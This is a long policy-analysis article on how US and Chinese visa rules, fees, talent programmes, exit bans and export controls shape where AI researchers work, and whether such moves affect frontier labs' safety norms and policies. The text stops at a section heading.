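# State competition for AI researchers and its effect on safety norms

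## What states compete for and what a safety norm is

State competition for artificial intelligence (AI) researchers is the effort by governments to attract and retain the people who build advanced AI systems, and to deny rivals those people or their knowledge. The United States and China are the main competitors. The researchers they most want tend to work in frontier labs, the companies or institutes that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Researchers who change country or employer take their technical skills with them. They may also bring habits of caution or drop them on arrival, and the workplace they leave may become less careful without them. Labs still largely decide for themselves how thoroughly to test a model before release, so these effects could matter well beyond the researchers' own careers.

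Governments keep track of AI researchers. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) states that non-citizens make up nearly half of the AI-relevant PhD graduates of American institutions, and that China produces more such PhDs than the United States. China also employed 40.6% of top AI researchers in 2025, up from 27.1% in 2022, according to Carnegie China figures in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

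### Why so few people matter

The group numbers in the thousands, and the field publishes many papers and releases a lot of code for free. Why, then, should a government care who employs these researchers?

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, traces modern AI to three inputs: computing power, data and algorithms. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year (2^(12/8)). The computing power that labs use for training has also grown about fivefold a year, so effective computing power has grown more than tenfold a year. A state that cannot buy enough chips therefore has a reason to want researchers, who develop the better algorithms.

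Some of what AI researchers know is protected only by secrecy. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, is compact enough to leak in a chat at a party. A spy can also steal such a secret from a laptop. Tacit knowledge is harder to steal because it is hard to write down, and people learn it by working beside those who have it.

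Suppose an engineer tries to reproduce a published training method from a paper that describes the network and the data. During the run, the model's error falls more slowly than the paper led the engineer to expect. Someone who has watched fifty such runs can often tell at a glance whether there is a bug or the method always starts this way, but would struggle to explain how.

*What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adopts Collins's classification of tacit knowledge and uses this skill, judging from the log whether an implementation is right, as an example of the somatic kind. Collins also describes two other kinds. Relational knowledge consists of details that authors omit because they assume the reader knows the earlier work. Collective knowledge consists of conventions that a whole community follows and no single member could easily state, such as the standard ways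 of preparing data.

They also define tacit knowledge formally, using four levels of information. R0 is the paper alone. R1 adds the text and code of the papers it cites, R2 adds the results of running one's own attempt, and R3 adds the code and run results of the wider community. Tacit knowledge is the set of decisions that nobody can settle from R0 but somebody can settle from R3. The somatic part is whatever becomes clear only between R1 and R2, when the code runs.

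So anyone who can study enough code and run enough experiments can recover tacit knowledge without hiring the person who has it. The same team built a software agent to do this, and on 40 recent papers its implementations performed, on average, within about 10% of the original code. But the agent could draw on public code from related papers. Frontier labs publish less, and a failed run at full scale costs far more than one on an academic benchmark. Hiring someone who has already made those mistakes is therefore likely to be cheaper.

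Some people doubt that insiders know much of value. The essay *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* argues that AI companies have little "secret sauce", since open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones despite less computing power and worse data. This is good evidence against the value of secrets but weaker evidence against the value of skill, because the developers of open-weight models employ experienced people too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that a stolen training recipe is worth little without the computing power, data and engineers to use it.

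A researcher without those things is in a similar position to the thief. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the contest as one between two national systems, because skilled people give a country an advantage only when they work in institutions that can turn their skill into products.

Human research judgement still had value in 2026, though AI may eventually make researchers less important. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models the scientific literature as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The models identified the right tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches that human researchers went on to pursue. In blind reviews, experts marked the AI proposals down most on their expected success. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a test of judgement at decision points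 in research and engineering work, the best of 14 models scored 59.7%. A government planning its talent policy ten years ahead should not rely on either result.

### States set the terms and companies make the offers

The state decides who gets a visa, which knowledge must stay secret and which research receives public money, but companies make the job offers. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a reported Meta offer of 250 million dollars over four years to one researcher. A ministry is unlikely to try to match that, but it can decide whether the researcher may enter the country and take the job.

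Much of what draws researchers to either country is therefore commercial. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, says that higher salaries, more computing power and talented colleagues attract researchers to American labs, including many from China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, write that Chinese researchers had few chances to work at the frontier at home five or ten years ago. Chinese companies and universities now offer them that work without a move across the world and a second language.

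Poaching means hiring staff away from a rival by approaching them directly, usually with a large offer. A returnee is a researcher who studied or worked abroad and then went back to their country of origin. Defection means leaving one state's service for a rival's, against the first state's wishes. A Chinese engineer who leaves a Californian company for one in Beijing is a returnee, and the Beijing company may have poached the engineer, but the engineer has not defected because they never served the American state. Comparisons with the Cold War tend to blur these distinctions.

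A company that loses someone to a rival has limited means of getting the knowledge back. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* recounts how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of obtaining trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. The accusation eventually rested on one recruiting presentation, in which the engineer allegedly disclosed training techniques for xAI's Grok 4 model. The judge dismissed the claim, in part because xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that it was hearing secrets. The judge ruled on what xAI had pleaded and did not decide how much the engineer's knowledge was worth. OpenAI then asked for more than a million dollars in legal fees. Trade-secret law also covers only secrets, so a company cannot use it to sue over a researcher's general skill at reading training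 logs.

### Norm, culture and policy

A safety norm is a shared expectation about what developers should do to prevent serious harm, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Such norms have wide support in principle. In the survey *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), experts on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, agreed strongly with a set of 50 practices for labs. Respondents from the labs agreed more strongly than those from universities or civil society, though agreeing in a survey did not commit them to adopting the practices.

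Whether people follow a safety norm under pressure, such as when it means a month's delay while a competitor ships, depends on their organisation's safety culture, meaning the habits, incentives and authority inside it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on the lessons of past technological disasters, gives an example from aviation, where a safety culture permits a junior pilot to override a senior one when safety requires it. The paper also repeats the scholar Silbey's warning that engineers like to treat culture as an operating system that can be installed. If Silbey is right, a lab cannot acquire a safety culture by hiring one careful person, however senior.

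A frontier safety policy is a lab's published statement of which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers twelve companies with such a policy. Nine had set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

xAI was one of the nine. Seven months later the expert panel behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) judged that xAI had no defined decision-making authority and no advisory, audit or oversight body, which left its thresholds "effectively non-binding". Here is a lab with a written policy, including conditions for stopping a release, and apparently without anyone whose job it is to stop one. The word "apparently" is needed. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its reviewers relied on public documents and a company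 survey that xAI did not return, so they could have missed an arrangement that exists only inside the company.

Other companies have the same gap as xAI. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers could not establish which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, 90% for its management-level risk committee but 0% for naming a person responsible for each key risk. Meta's whistleblowing policy is of reasonable quality, according to the Future of Life Institute, but the company has also enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which can restrict what departing employees say.

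Policies also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. The safety index's reviewers complain that in the first of those five, Anthropic retreated from its promise to pause unilaterally if the danger grew too great. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar promises, and some of the companies made their caution depend on what competitors do. Competition can therefore weaken a norm even when no researchers move. Because policies change so often, a new policy soon after a prominent hire is also poor evidence that the hire caused it.

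### Three links

Whether state competition affects safety depends on which researchers move because of a rule and how those moves affect their old and new workplaces. A move changes what people at both workplaces know, and it may also change how carefully they work.

On the first link, which researchers move matters as much as how many. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, who expects visa limits and security reviews to affect researchers differently by rank. The analyst expects elite researchers to still have the networks and resources to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," the analyst says. If this forecast is right, a restriction could reduce the flow of know-how even if the most prominent researchers moved as freely as before.

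Economists have studied the second link for decades in other industries, and there is now work on AI. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses some 535 million employment records to map moves between firms from 2010 to 2022. It scores each firm by its position in the network, and the score is higher when staff arrive from well-connected firms. A rise of one standard deviation in the score was associated with a company value about 2.3% higher the following year, after controlling for workforce size. That fits the idea that workers take know-how with them when they move, though investors may simply like firms that attract talent. The study leaves out moves between the world regions it covers, and because it measures company value, it can't show whether firms that rise in the network also become more reckless.

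No study appears to measure the third link directly, at least among preprints, where most AI research first appears, though management or sociology journals may have one. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) gives a historical account of safety-minded staff leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, but does not measure the link. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found a close-knit AI safety community that relies on trust, reputation and shared jargon. If researchers share norms with friends as well as coworkers, they might keep those norms after changing jobs, but no one seems to have tested this by following researchers who moved. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 empirical studies, ends by calling for research inside frontier labs, where it is hard to recruit participants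 and get companies to be open.

Even with access, it would be hard to tell how a researcher's move affects safety norms, because careful researchers probably prefer careful labs. If they do, a lab full of cautious recruits may have been cautious before they came, and the lab they left may already have been growing less cautious, which could be why they left. Showing that the move changed either lab would require knowing how that lab would have behaved without it.

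Several kinds of evidence bear on the chain. Legal texts show what governments allow and forbid, and headcounts show where researchers went. Formal models show how a move could affect safety practice under given assumptions. The histories of physicists, rocket engineers and biologists are useful because their outcomes are known. Natural experiments come closest to isolating a cause, because they compare people affected by an outside event, such as a change in law, with similar people who were not. Other evidence comes from records of moves between American and British labs, the Chinese record of returnees and safety research, and surveys in which researchers give their reasons for moving. No single kind is conclusive, because the studies that isolate a cause come from other fields or measure something other than caution, while those that observe AI labs cannot separate what a newcomer changed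 from what the lab would have done anyway.

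## Visas, grants and recruitment programmes

The United States has no visa specifically for AI researchers. American labs hiring from abroad must use categories that Congress wrote for skilled workers in general or for people of "extraordinary ability". China runs programmes to recruit scientists from abroad, and since 2025 several smaller competitors have offered funding to researchers unsettled by American policy.

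### The American routes

An H-1B visa lets an American employer hire a foreign worker with specialised knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree. It lasts three years and can be extended for three more, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026). Congress allows 65,000 new visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with a master's degree or doctorate from an American university. Universities and some research organisations can hire outside this cap. Employers registered 343,981 candidates for the 2026 fiscal year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that argues for more skilled immigration, estimates that the government had to select about 120,000 of them to fill the 85,000 places. A company therefore had roughly a one-in-three chance of getting the person it wanted.

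The government used to pick visa lottery winners at random. It now weights the lottery by wage, so a job at the highest of four wage levels gets four entries and a job at the lowest gets one. This should help labs that pay their researchers well, though lawyers writing in the National Law Review warned that the rule could be challenged in court.

A researcher with a strong record can avoid the lottery by applying for an O-1A visa, which has no annual cap, lasts up to three years at first and is open to people at the very top of their field. Applicants without a Nobel-level prize can qualify by meeting three of eight criteria, which include publishing scholarly articles, judging other people's work, making original contributions of major significance and earning a high salary. An AI researcher who publishes at the main conferences, reviews for them and is paid a frontier lab's salary may well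 meet three before turning thirty. Engineers find it harder to qualify if their best work is confidential to their employer.

Both visas are temporary. Most researchers who seek permanent residence (a "green card") use one of two employment categories. EB-1 covers people with extraordinary ability, and outstanding professors and researchers. EB-2 covers people with advanced degrees, who may ask the government to waive the job offer requirement because their work is in the national interest. The law provides about 140,000 employment green cards a year, including those for family members, and generally limits the nationals of any one country to 7% of the total. Chinese and Indian applicants can therefore wait years longer than French applicants with the same qualifications.

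That wait may matter for safety. An H-1B worker who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. If such a worker thinks the lab has rushed a model's tests, objecting is riskier than it would be for a citizen. The rule therefore gives visa holders an incentive to stay quiet, but whether those in AI labs actually object less is an open question.

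### The $100,000 fee and what came after it

On 19 September 2025 President Trump issued a proclamation requiring a $100,000 payment for new H-1B workers entering from abroad. Officials could make exceptions in the national interest, but they called these "extraordinarily rare" and required, among other things, that no American worker be available for the role, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee*. The fee did not apply to renewals or to foreign students already in the country, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). A Chinese doctoral student finishing at Stanford could therefore join a lab without the fee, but it would apply to a Tsinghua graduate applying from Beijing.

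Federal judges have disagreed over whether the $100,000 H-1B fee is lawful. In December 2025 Judge Beryl Howell rejected a challenge by the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, holding that Congress had given the president broad authority to act, according to the Center for Immigration Studies' *Court Rejects Chamber of Commerce’s Bid to Bar $100K H-1B Entry Bar*. On 8 June 2026 another federal judge struck the fee down, reasoning that it was a tax regardless of what the government called it. An appeals court then refused to suspend that order, so the government cannot collect the fee anywhere in the country during the appeal, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *First Circuit Denies Government's Request to Stay Decision*.

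Trump nevertheless extended the $100,000 H-1B fee by a year in the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026). A second judge blocked it within two weeks, according to IANS's *Second US judge blocks $100,000 H-1B fee* (2026). The California judge found that the agencies had violated rulemaking procedure, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*. The law firm Fredrikson does not expect a final decision in the first appeal until 2027, and the case may then go to the Supreme Court.

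Meanwhile, the government has tried a different legal basis with the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions*, an August 2026 proposal to charge $103,265 for every petition under the cap. This fee would also apply to the Stanford student. *Trump Administration Proposes New Six-figure H-1B Fee* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the proposal would exempt universities, government research bodies and nonprofit research organisations, and that it does not provide for a refund if the government refuses the petition. A nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities might therefore be exempt, while a frontier lab organised as a company would have to pay.

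A further proposal in October would impose fees on optional practical training (OPT), which lets foreign students work in their field around the time they graduate. Many use it as a bridge to an H-1B. The Department of Homeland Security's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) would charge $70,000 for the first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. Shen (2026), writing for the Chamber of Commerce in *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*, calls this a prohibitive tax on the start of America's talent pipeline and points out that the university would have to pay before it could recommend the student.

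If both proposals became final as written, a foreign student who earns a doctorate in machine learning, takes practical training with one extension and then moves to an H-1B at a company would generate fees of $70,000, $30,000 and $103,265. The total of $203,265 is less than a tenth of one per cent of Meta's reported $250 million offer, but about twenty months' pay for the average new H-1B worker, based on the salary IFP uses in its calculations. A rich lab could readily pay such fees for a star and still hesitate to pay them for a promising beginner. IFP accepts that a higher price could steer scarce visas to the most valued people, but thinks this one is far too high, and cites five analyses in which employer demand falls by between 63% and 91%.

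Those percentages describe H-1B employers in general. Petitions for workers abroad fell by 91% while the first fee was in force, and registrations by large IT outsourcing firms fell by a reported 92%, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026). Such firms hire in bulk at ordinary salaries, so their hiring could collapse while hiring at the frontier labs changed little.

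### Limits on Chinese students

Fees apply to every nationality, but a proclamation from May 2020, which the Biden administration kept, applies only to Chinese nationals. It bars graduate students and researchers who have studied at, worked for or taken money from an organisation that supports Beijing's "military-civil fusion strategy", the policy of putting civilian technology to military use. Undergraduates are exempt. The proclamation does not name the organisations, so applicants cannot tell from it whether their own university counts.

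Policy since then has been erratic. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later Trump said 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome.

A US rule change in July 2026 affects all foreign students, but doctoral students most. Under the old rule, students could stay for as long as their course lasted. The new rule, due to take effect on 15 September 2026, limits their stay to a fixed period of up to four years, according to McKenzie. American doctorates usually take longer than that. *New F-1 Rule Could Delay OPT Hiring and Interrupt Employment* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that many students will also need an extension of stay before they can begin practical training, which could delay the start of a job. Someone choosing between a doctorate in California and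 one in Beijing now has to consider the risk that an official might refuse an extension halfway through.

### China's programmes

The Chinese Communist Party launched the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008 to recruit scientists from abroad, most of them of Chinese origin. Senior recruits received a personal subsidy of one million yuan, then about $150,000, plus research funding. A branch for younger scientists, generally under 40 and with a doctorate, paid half that subsidy and added a grant of one to three million yuan. The plan had recruited about 7,000 people by the late 2010s.

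China's Thousand Talents Plan also created a problem of research ethics, because some recruits kept their American posts and did not disclose their Chinese ones. The best-known case is Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist whose contract with a university in Wuhan promised up to $50,000 a month. An American jury convicted him in 2021 of lying to investigators about the plan and of tax offences, and in 2025 he took a post in Shenzhen. Recruits could legally take Chinese money, but concealing it broke the disclosure rules on which American funders rely. The plan made concealment easier by not publicising such arrangements.

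Under American pressure, China stopped publicising the plan around 2018. Its successor in sensitive technologies is Qiming, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees. Reuters reported in 2023 that Qiming offered help with buying a home and signing bonuses of three to five million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000), and preferred people trained at leading foreign universities. The programme does not publish the names of those it selects, so outsiders cannot count its AI researchers. It has also approached top researchers with no ties to China, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

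Grants reach researchers earlier in their careers. The National Natural Science Foundation of China has a fund for excellent young scientists from overseas, which pays one to three million yuan over three years. Applicants must be under 40, must normally have worked abroad for at least three years, and must give up their foreign job to work full time in China. The last condition prevents double appointments like Lieber's and ensures that researchers who take the grant move to China.

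Since October 2025 China has also offered a K visa for young foreigners in science and technology. Applicants need a degree in a relevant field from a recognised institution, or a teaching or research job at one. They do not need an invitation from a Chinese employer, whereas the American H-1B process has to start with an employer. The K visa's stated purposes are exchange, entrepreneurship and related business activity, so it is unclear how useful it is to someone seeking an ordinary job.

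China's recruitment programmes serve President Xi Jinping's aim of gaining "competitive advantages in talent competition" by 2035. They have had modest success with foreigners so far. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that China has "flung open its doors" but still finds them hard to attract. Language is probably part of the reason, and the programmes have always worked best on people returning home.

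### Smaller competitors

Britain, the European Union, Canada and the United Arab Emirates offer AI researchers residence, research money or both. They cannot match the American labs' pay or China's supply of graduates.

| | Offer | Who qualifies | Size and known uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Global Talent visa of up to five years with no job offer; a separate fund for relocation and research costs | Visa: winners of listed prizes, or people whom a recognised body endorses. Fund: researchers whom one of 12 chosen institutions recruits | Fund of £54 million over five years, meant for 60 to 80 researchers, team members included |
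| European Union | "Choose Europe": research grants, with up to €2 million extra from the European Research Council for those who move to Europe | Researchers of any nationality, chosen on merit, with a European host | €500 million for 2025 to 2027, spread over several funding lines with no single count of recruits |
| Canada | Research chairs, laboratory funding and posts for early-career researchers | Researchers abroad, Canadians included, whom a Canadian institution nominates | Up to C$1.7 billion, with a target of more than 1,000 researchers |
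| United Arab Emirates | "Golden visa": ten years' renewable residence without an employer's sponsorship | For scientists, a recommendation from the Emirates Scientists Council; other routes for investors and skilled workers | Dubai alone issued about 158,000 in 2023, across all categories |

The last figure is so large because it includes people who bought property. Uptake numbers can also mislead because people can apply without intending to move. An application costs little, and a successful applicant can stay in the United States. In July 2023 Canada offered 10,000 open work permits to holders of American H-1B visas, and applicants filled the quota within two days. This suggests that many skilled workers wanted a way out of the American system in case they needed one.

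The European and Canadian schemes mostly fund university posts. An academic grant of two million euros is generous, but it does not buy the computing power of a frontier lab. A researcher who wants to train the largest models would probably take a job in America if they could get a visa. These programmes seem better suited to research that needs fewer chips, including a good deal of safety research.

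### What the schemes ask about safety

None of these programmes appears to screen recruits, or the labs that want them, for adherence to safety norms. The American categories are based on degrees, acclaim, wages and job offers. The closest thing to a safety question is on the form an employer files for an H-1B or O-1A worker, where it must certify whether it needs an export licence before giving the worker access to controlled technology. This certification protects secrets but does not cover whether the lab tests its models.

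Public research money comes with more conditions. Horizon Europe, the EU programme behind much of Choose Europe, requires applicants to complete an ethics self-assessment, with a section on AI that covers human oversight and possible harm to society. China's science foundation requires applicants to commit to research integrity, and Chinese rules in force since December 2023 require ethics review of some AI research, whoever carries it out. British and Canadian funders require ethical review for work with human participants. All of these conditions attach to a project or an institution, so the self-assessment for a Choose Europe grant would not cover a researcher's later work at a start-up.

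American law already ties visa sponsorship to employers' conduct by temporarily barring those that seriously violate the H-1B wage rules from sponsoring workers. Before letting a lab hire from abroad, a government could similarly require it to name someone with the power to halt a release, though no state seems to have tried this.

### Is open recruitment safer?

People who want open borders for researchers usually argue from national advantage. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and contends that shutting such people out would push them towards foreign competitors. The safety argument is that, if the most capable models will appear wherever the best researchers gather, it is better for those researchers to gather where courts, journalists and legislators can scrutinise the labs. A researcher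 refused entry to the United States may do the same work in a place where outsiders learn less about it.

Much of this is persuasive, but it depends on the country that wins the researchers having better oversight and keeping it. The American record is mixed, given the labs' retreat from their promises to pause, and adding more talented researchers there could speed up the race. Oversight also depends on the employer, not only the country. Alphabet, Google's parent, has moved to expand in India as American visa rules have tightened, according to BNN Bloomberg. An engineer who cannot get an American visa and is hired by Google in Bangalore instead still works under Google's safety policy, which weakens the claim that every researcher kept out of the United States goes to a less careful lab.

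An organised group now advocates restricting entry rather than recruiting abroad. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) reports that Humans First, a conservative-led American group that wants stronger AI guardrails, published an "America First AI Policy" platform in October 2026 that combines those guardrails with export controls and visa restrictions. There is a coherent case for this combination, though it surprises people who think of AI safety as an internationalist cause. Guardrails slow the labs that obey them. If those labs also train people who later take the know-how to a rival without guardrails, the country loses ground and the world gets little of the benefit of its caution. Restricting entry reduces that transfer. It may also slow the frontier itself, which gives regulators more time, and it could win the support of voters who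 resent the labs for hiring abroad.

Most foreign AI researchers who come to the United States seem to stay, so a blanket ban on their entry would probably keep out mainly people who would not have taken their experience to a rival state. Of 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025 and ten had gone to China, according to Carnegie research cited in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). A ban would have turned away the 87 as well as the ten, and some of the 87 would have spent those years in Chinese labs. It would also exclude foreigners who work on safety. A narrower restriction, aimed at people with real ties to a rival state, avoids much of this objection but requires a reliable way to identify them.

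The disagreement depends on where rejected researchers go and whether the work done there is less careful, and neither side has established either one. On where they go, supporters of open recruitment have the stronger argument about Chinese researchers, who now have strong employers at home. Their argument is weaker for Indian or Brazilian researchers, who might end up in London or Toronto.

Legal texts cannot settle either point. They show what a government is willing to pay or forbid, and for whom, but even its intent can be hard to infer from them. The H-1B proposal would raise the $8.8 billion the government wants only if companies kept filing 85,000 petitions a year at the new price, yet Stuart Anderson of the National Foundation for American Policy suspects the real purpose is to end employers' use of the visa.

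The texts contain even less information about who moved because of them. Times Higher Education reports that Chinese scientists who went home, or observers explaining their decisions, have cited talent programmes, larger research budgets, American suspicion since the espionage investigations of 2018, racism at work and the chance to do leading research in China. A researcher who receives a bonus from the Qiming talent programme may have decided to return before applying for it.

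## Exit bans, export controls and vetting

China and the United States also try to stop people from taking AI know-how abroad. China relies mainly on travel restrictions. The United States lets researchers leave, but it limits what foreigners may learn while they work there and prosecutes people who take secrets with them. Both approaches could affect safety, because the rules cover people who test models as well as those who build them.

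### China's exit bans

An exit ban is a government order that stops a person from leaving the country. China's cabinet, the State Council, added a ground for such bans in Order No. 841, issued on 31 July 2026 and effective from 15 September. Article 4 allows the Ministry of Commerce or another State Council department to bar a Chinese citizen from leaving if that person has violated export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security, according to Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

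On paper, the authorities are not allowed to restrict someone's exit solely because of an occupation or employer, according to Song and Guan of the Chinese law firm Han Kun. But an export violation can be hard to recognise, because technology can be shared across borders in conversation. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access or a spoken exchange could count as a transfer abroad, and they say AI research staff, among others, should take particular care. They also recommend a legal review when an employee plans to join an overseas competitor. China has restricted exports of some AI techniques, including personalised recommendation, since 2020. An engineer who described an unreleased recommendation system in a job interview with a Singaporean company might therefore have broken the rules before leaving China.

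Article 4 sets no time limit on these technology bans, though it limits bans on people who obtained travel documents by fraud or harmed national security while abroad to between six months and three years. Under Article 6, the authorities must give the person written reasons and explain how to seek redress, unless notice could affect national security. Officials could easily invoke that exception in an AI case, so some people may first learn of a ban at the airport.

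Even before Order No. 841, the government could stop researchers from leaving under a law in force since 2013, which let State Council departments hold back people whose departure might endanger national security. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese export-control body, treats Article 4 as a clearer legal basis for a power that China had already used. It also notes that the 2013 law lets the authorities stop foreign criminal suspects from leaving, and that they might apply this to a foreigner accused of breaking export controls.

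The new text may mainly affect people who never receive a ban. The law firm CMS, in *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*, expects Chinese companies to become more cautious about technology deals with foreigners. Individual researchers have the same incentive. When it is unclear what counts as a violation and the penalty has no fixed end, it is safer to say less to colleagues abroad.

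### Travel approvals for AI staff

Some Chinese AI researchers need permission to travel abroad even if nobody accuses them of breaking a rule. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that government agencies had begun to require approval before foreign trips by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*). Officials choose these people for the strategic importance of their work.

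China had long imposed similar limits on executives of state-owned companies and on scientists in sensitive fields. It extended them to private firms more recently, and to some families in September. 黃 (2026) relays a second Bloomberg report in *怕都跑去美國？*, an article for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, that spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives now need approval even for short trips. Bloomberg's anonymous sources did not describe a blanket ban, and it remains unclear whether the relatives of all restricted staff need permission. The sources expected the list of restricted people to grow.

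These approvals have a different legal footing from Article 4. Song and Guan state that Order No. 841 does not create a new system of exit approval. For public officials, they distinguish an employer's internal travel rules from an exit ban. Failing to get internal approval is generally an administrative matter, whereas border officers act when a competent authority has imposed a ban and notified them. The consequences for an AI engineer at a private company who travels without approval are less clear, because the government has not published the rules. The engineer may also be unable to demand the written reasons that Article 6 normally guarantees.

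The policy could drive away some of the people it is meant to keep. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) reports Bloomberg's assessment that Chinese specialists with global ambitions may have to choose between staying at home and leaving early in their careers. A 25-year-old who expects to become important enough to restrict has a reason to leave now. Someone already in California who visits parents in Hangzhou now risks being unable to leave China again. That risk works against China's recruitment programmes, including Qiming, because people are more willing to return if they believe they can leave again.

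Travel restrictions also hinder safety research, though how much is unknown. Researchers learn how other labs test their models partly by meeting the people who run the tests. An official who refuses a trip because a researcher knows valuable training methods also prevents that researcher from discussing tests there.

### The undone sale of Manus

Manus, a start-up founded in Wuhan and Beijing, makes an AI agent that can write code and do market research. It runs on Western language models and has none of its own (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). In the summer of 2025, the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion and promised that no Chinese ownership would remain.

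In March 2026, China barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered the parties to undo Meta's purchase of the company, citing only laws and regulations.

Meta's purchase of Manus was the first completed deal that China reversed under its foreign-investment security rules, according to the law firm O'Melveny in *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Officials had also considered controls on technology exports and data transfers, but those would not have let them reverse a change of ownership. Moving to Singapore did not protect Manus, whose technology and founders came from China. *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (TechNode,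 2026) reports that by September the company was operating independently again under its founders. It is unclear whether the founders can now travel.

Manus trained no frontier model, so China was protecting a product and the people who knew how to build it, rather than model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The exit bans also gave officials leverage over the founders that they could not have had if both men had stayed in Singapore. Other founders may decide to leave China before they have anything valuable to sell, and then avoid going back.

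### How the deemed export rule works

The United States regulates the knowledge that a researcher receives more than the researcher's travel. Under the deemed export rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's country. Suppose a Chinese engineer on an H-1B visa joins an American company and asks to see the design of a manufacturing process for advanced chips. The company has to work through several steps:

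1. It checks whether the Export Administration Regulations, the rules for goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, cover the information. They generally exclude published work and fundamental research intended for publication.
2. It classifies the information against the Commerce Department's control list, which determines the countries for which an export needs a licence.
3. It checks whether the engineer is a foreign person, meaning someone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. A Chinese citizen with a green card is not a foreign person under this definition.
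4. It identifies the relevant country, normally that of the engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer who left China and became a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian.
5. If an export to that country needs a licence and no exception applies, the company must obtain one before it releases the information. Letting the engineer read the design is a release, and so is explaining it aloud.

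Each licence application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to judge the risk that the technology will reach someone else. The company must keep the engineer away from the controlled work while it waits for a decision. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, by Khawam and Schnabel in Just Security, says that exceptions cover some releases to citizens of partner countries, but that Chinese citizens have no comparable exception.

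Companies manage these duties through a technology control plan, a written procedure for deciding who may see which information. The Commerce Department looks for commitment from senior managers, physical and information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Chip companies and defence contractors have used such plans for decades.

Ordinary knowledge of how to train a language model usually needs no licence, so the rule does little to stop a researcher from learning it in California and using it in Beijing. The rule is harder to apply when a model can produce controlled technical information. An ordinary company keeps a controlled design in a file, and an access log shows who opened it, but a model can generate such information in response to a question even if no file contained it before. Khawam and Schnabel therefore recommend that labs log what staff ask their internal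 models and what the models produce. They think most employees will never need access to anything controlled.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

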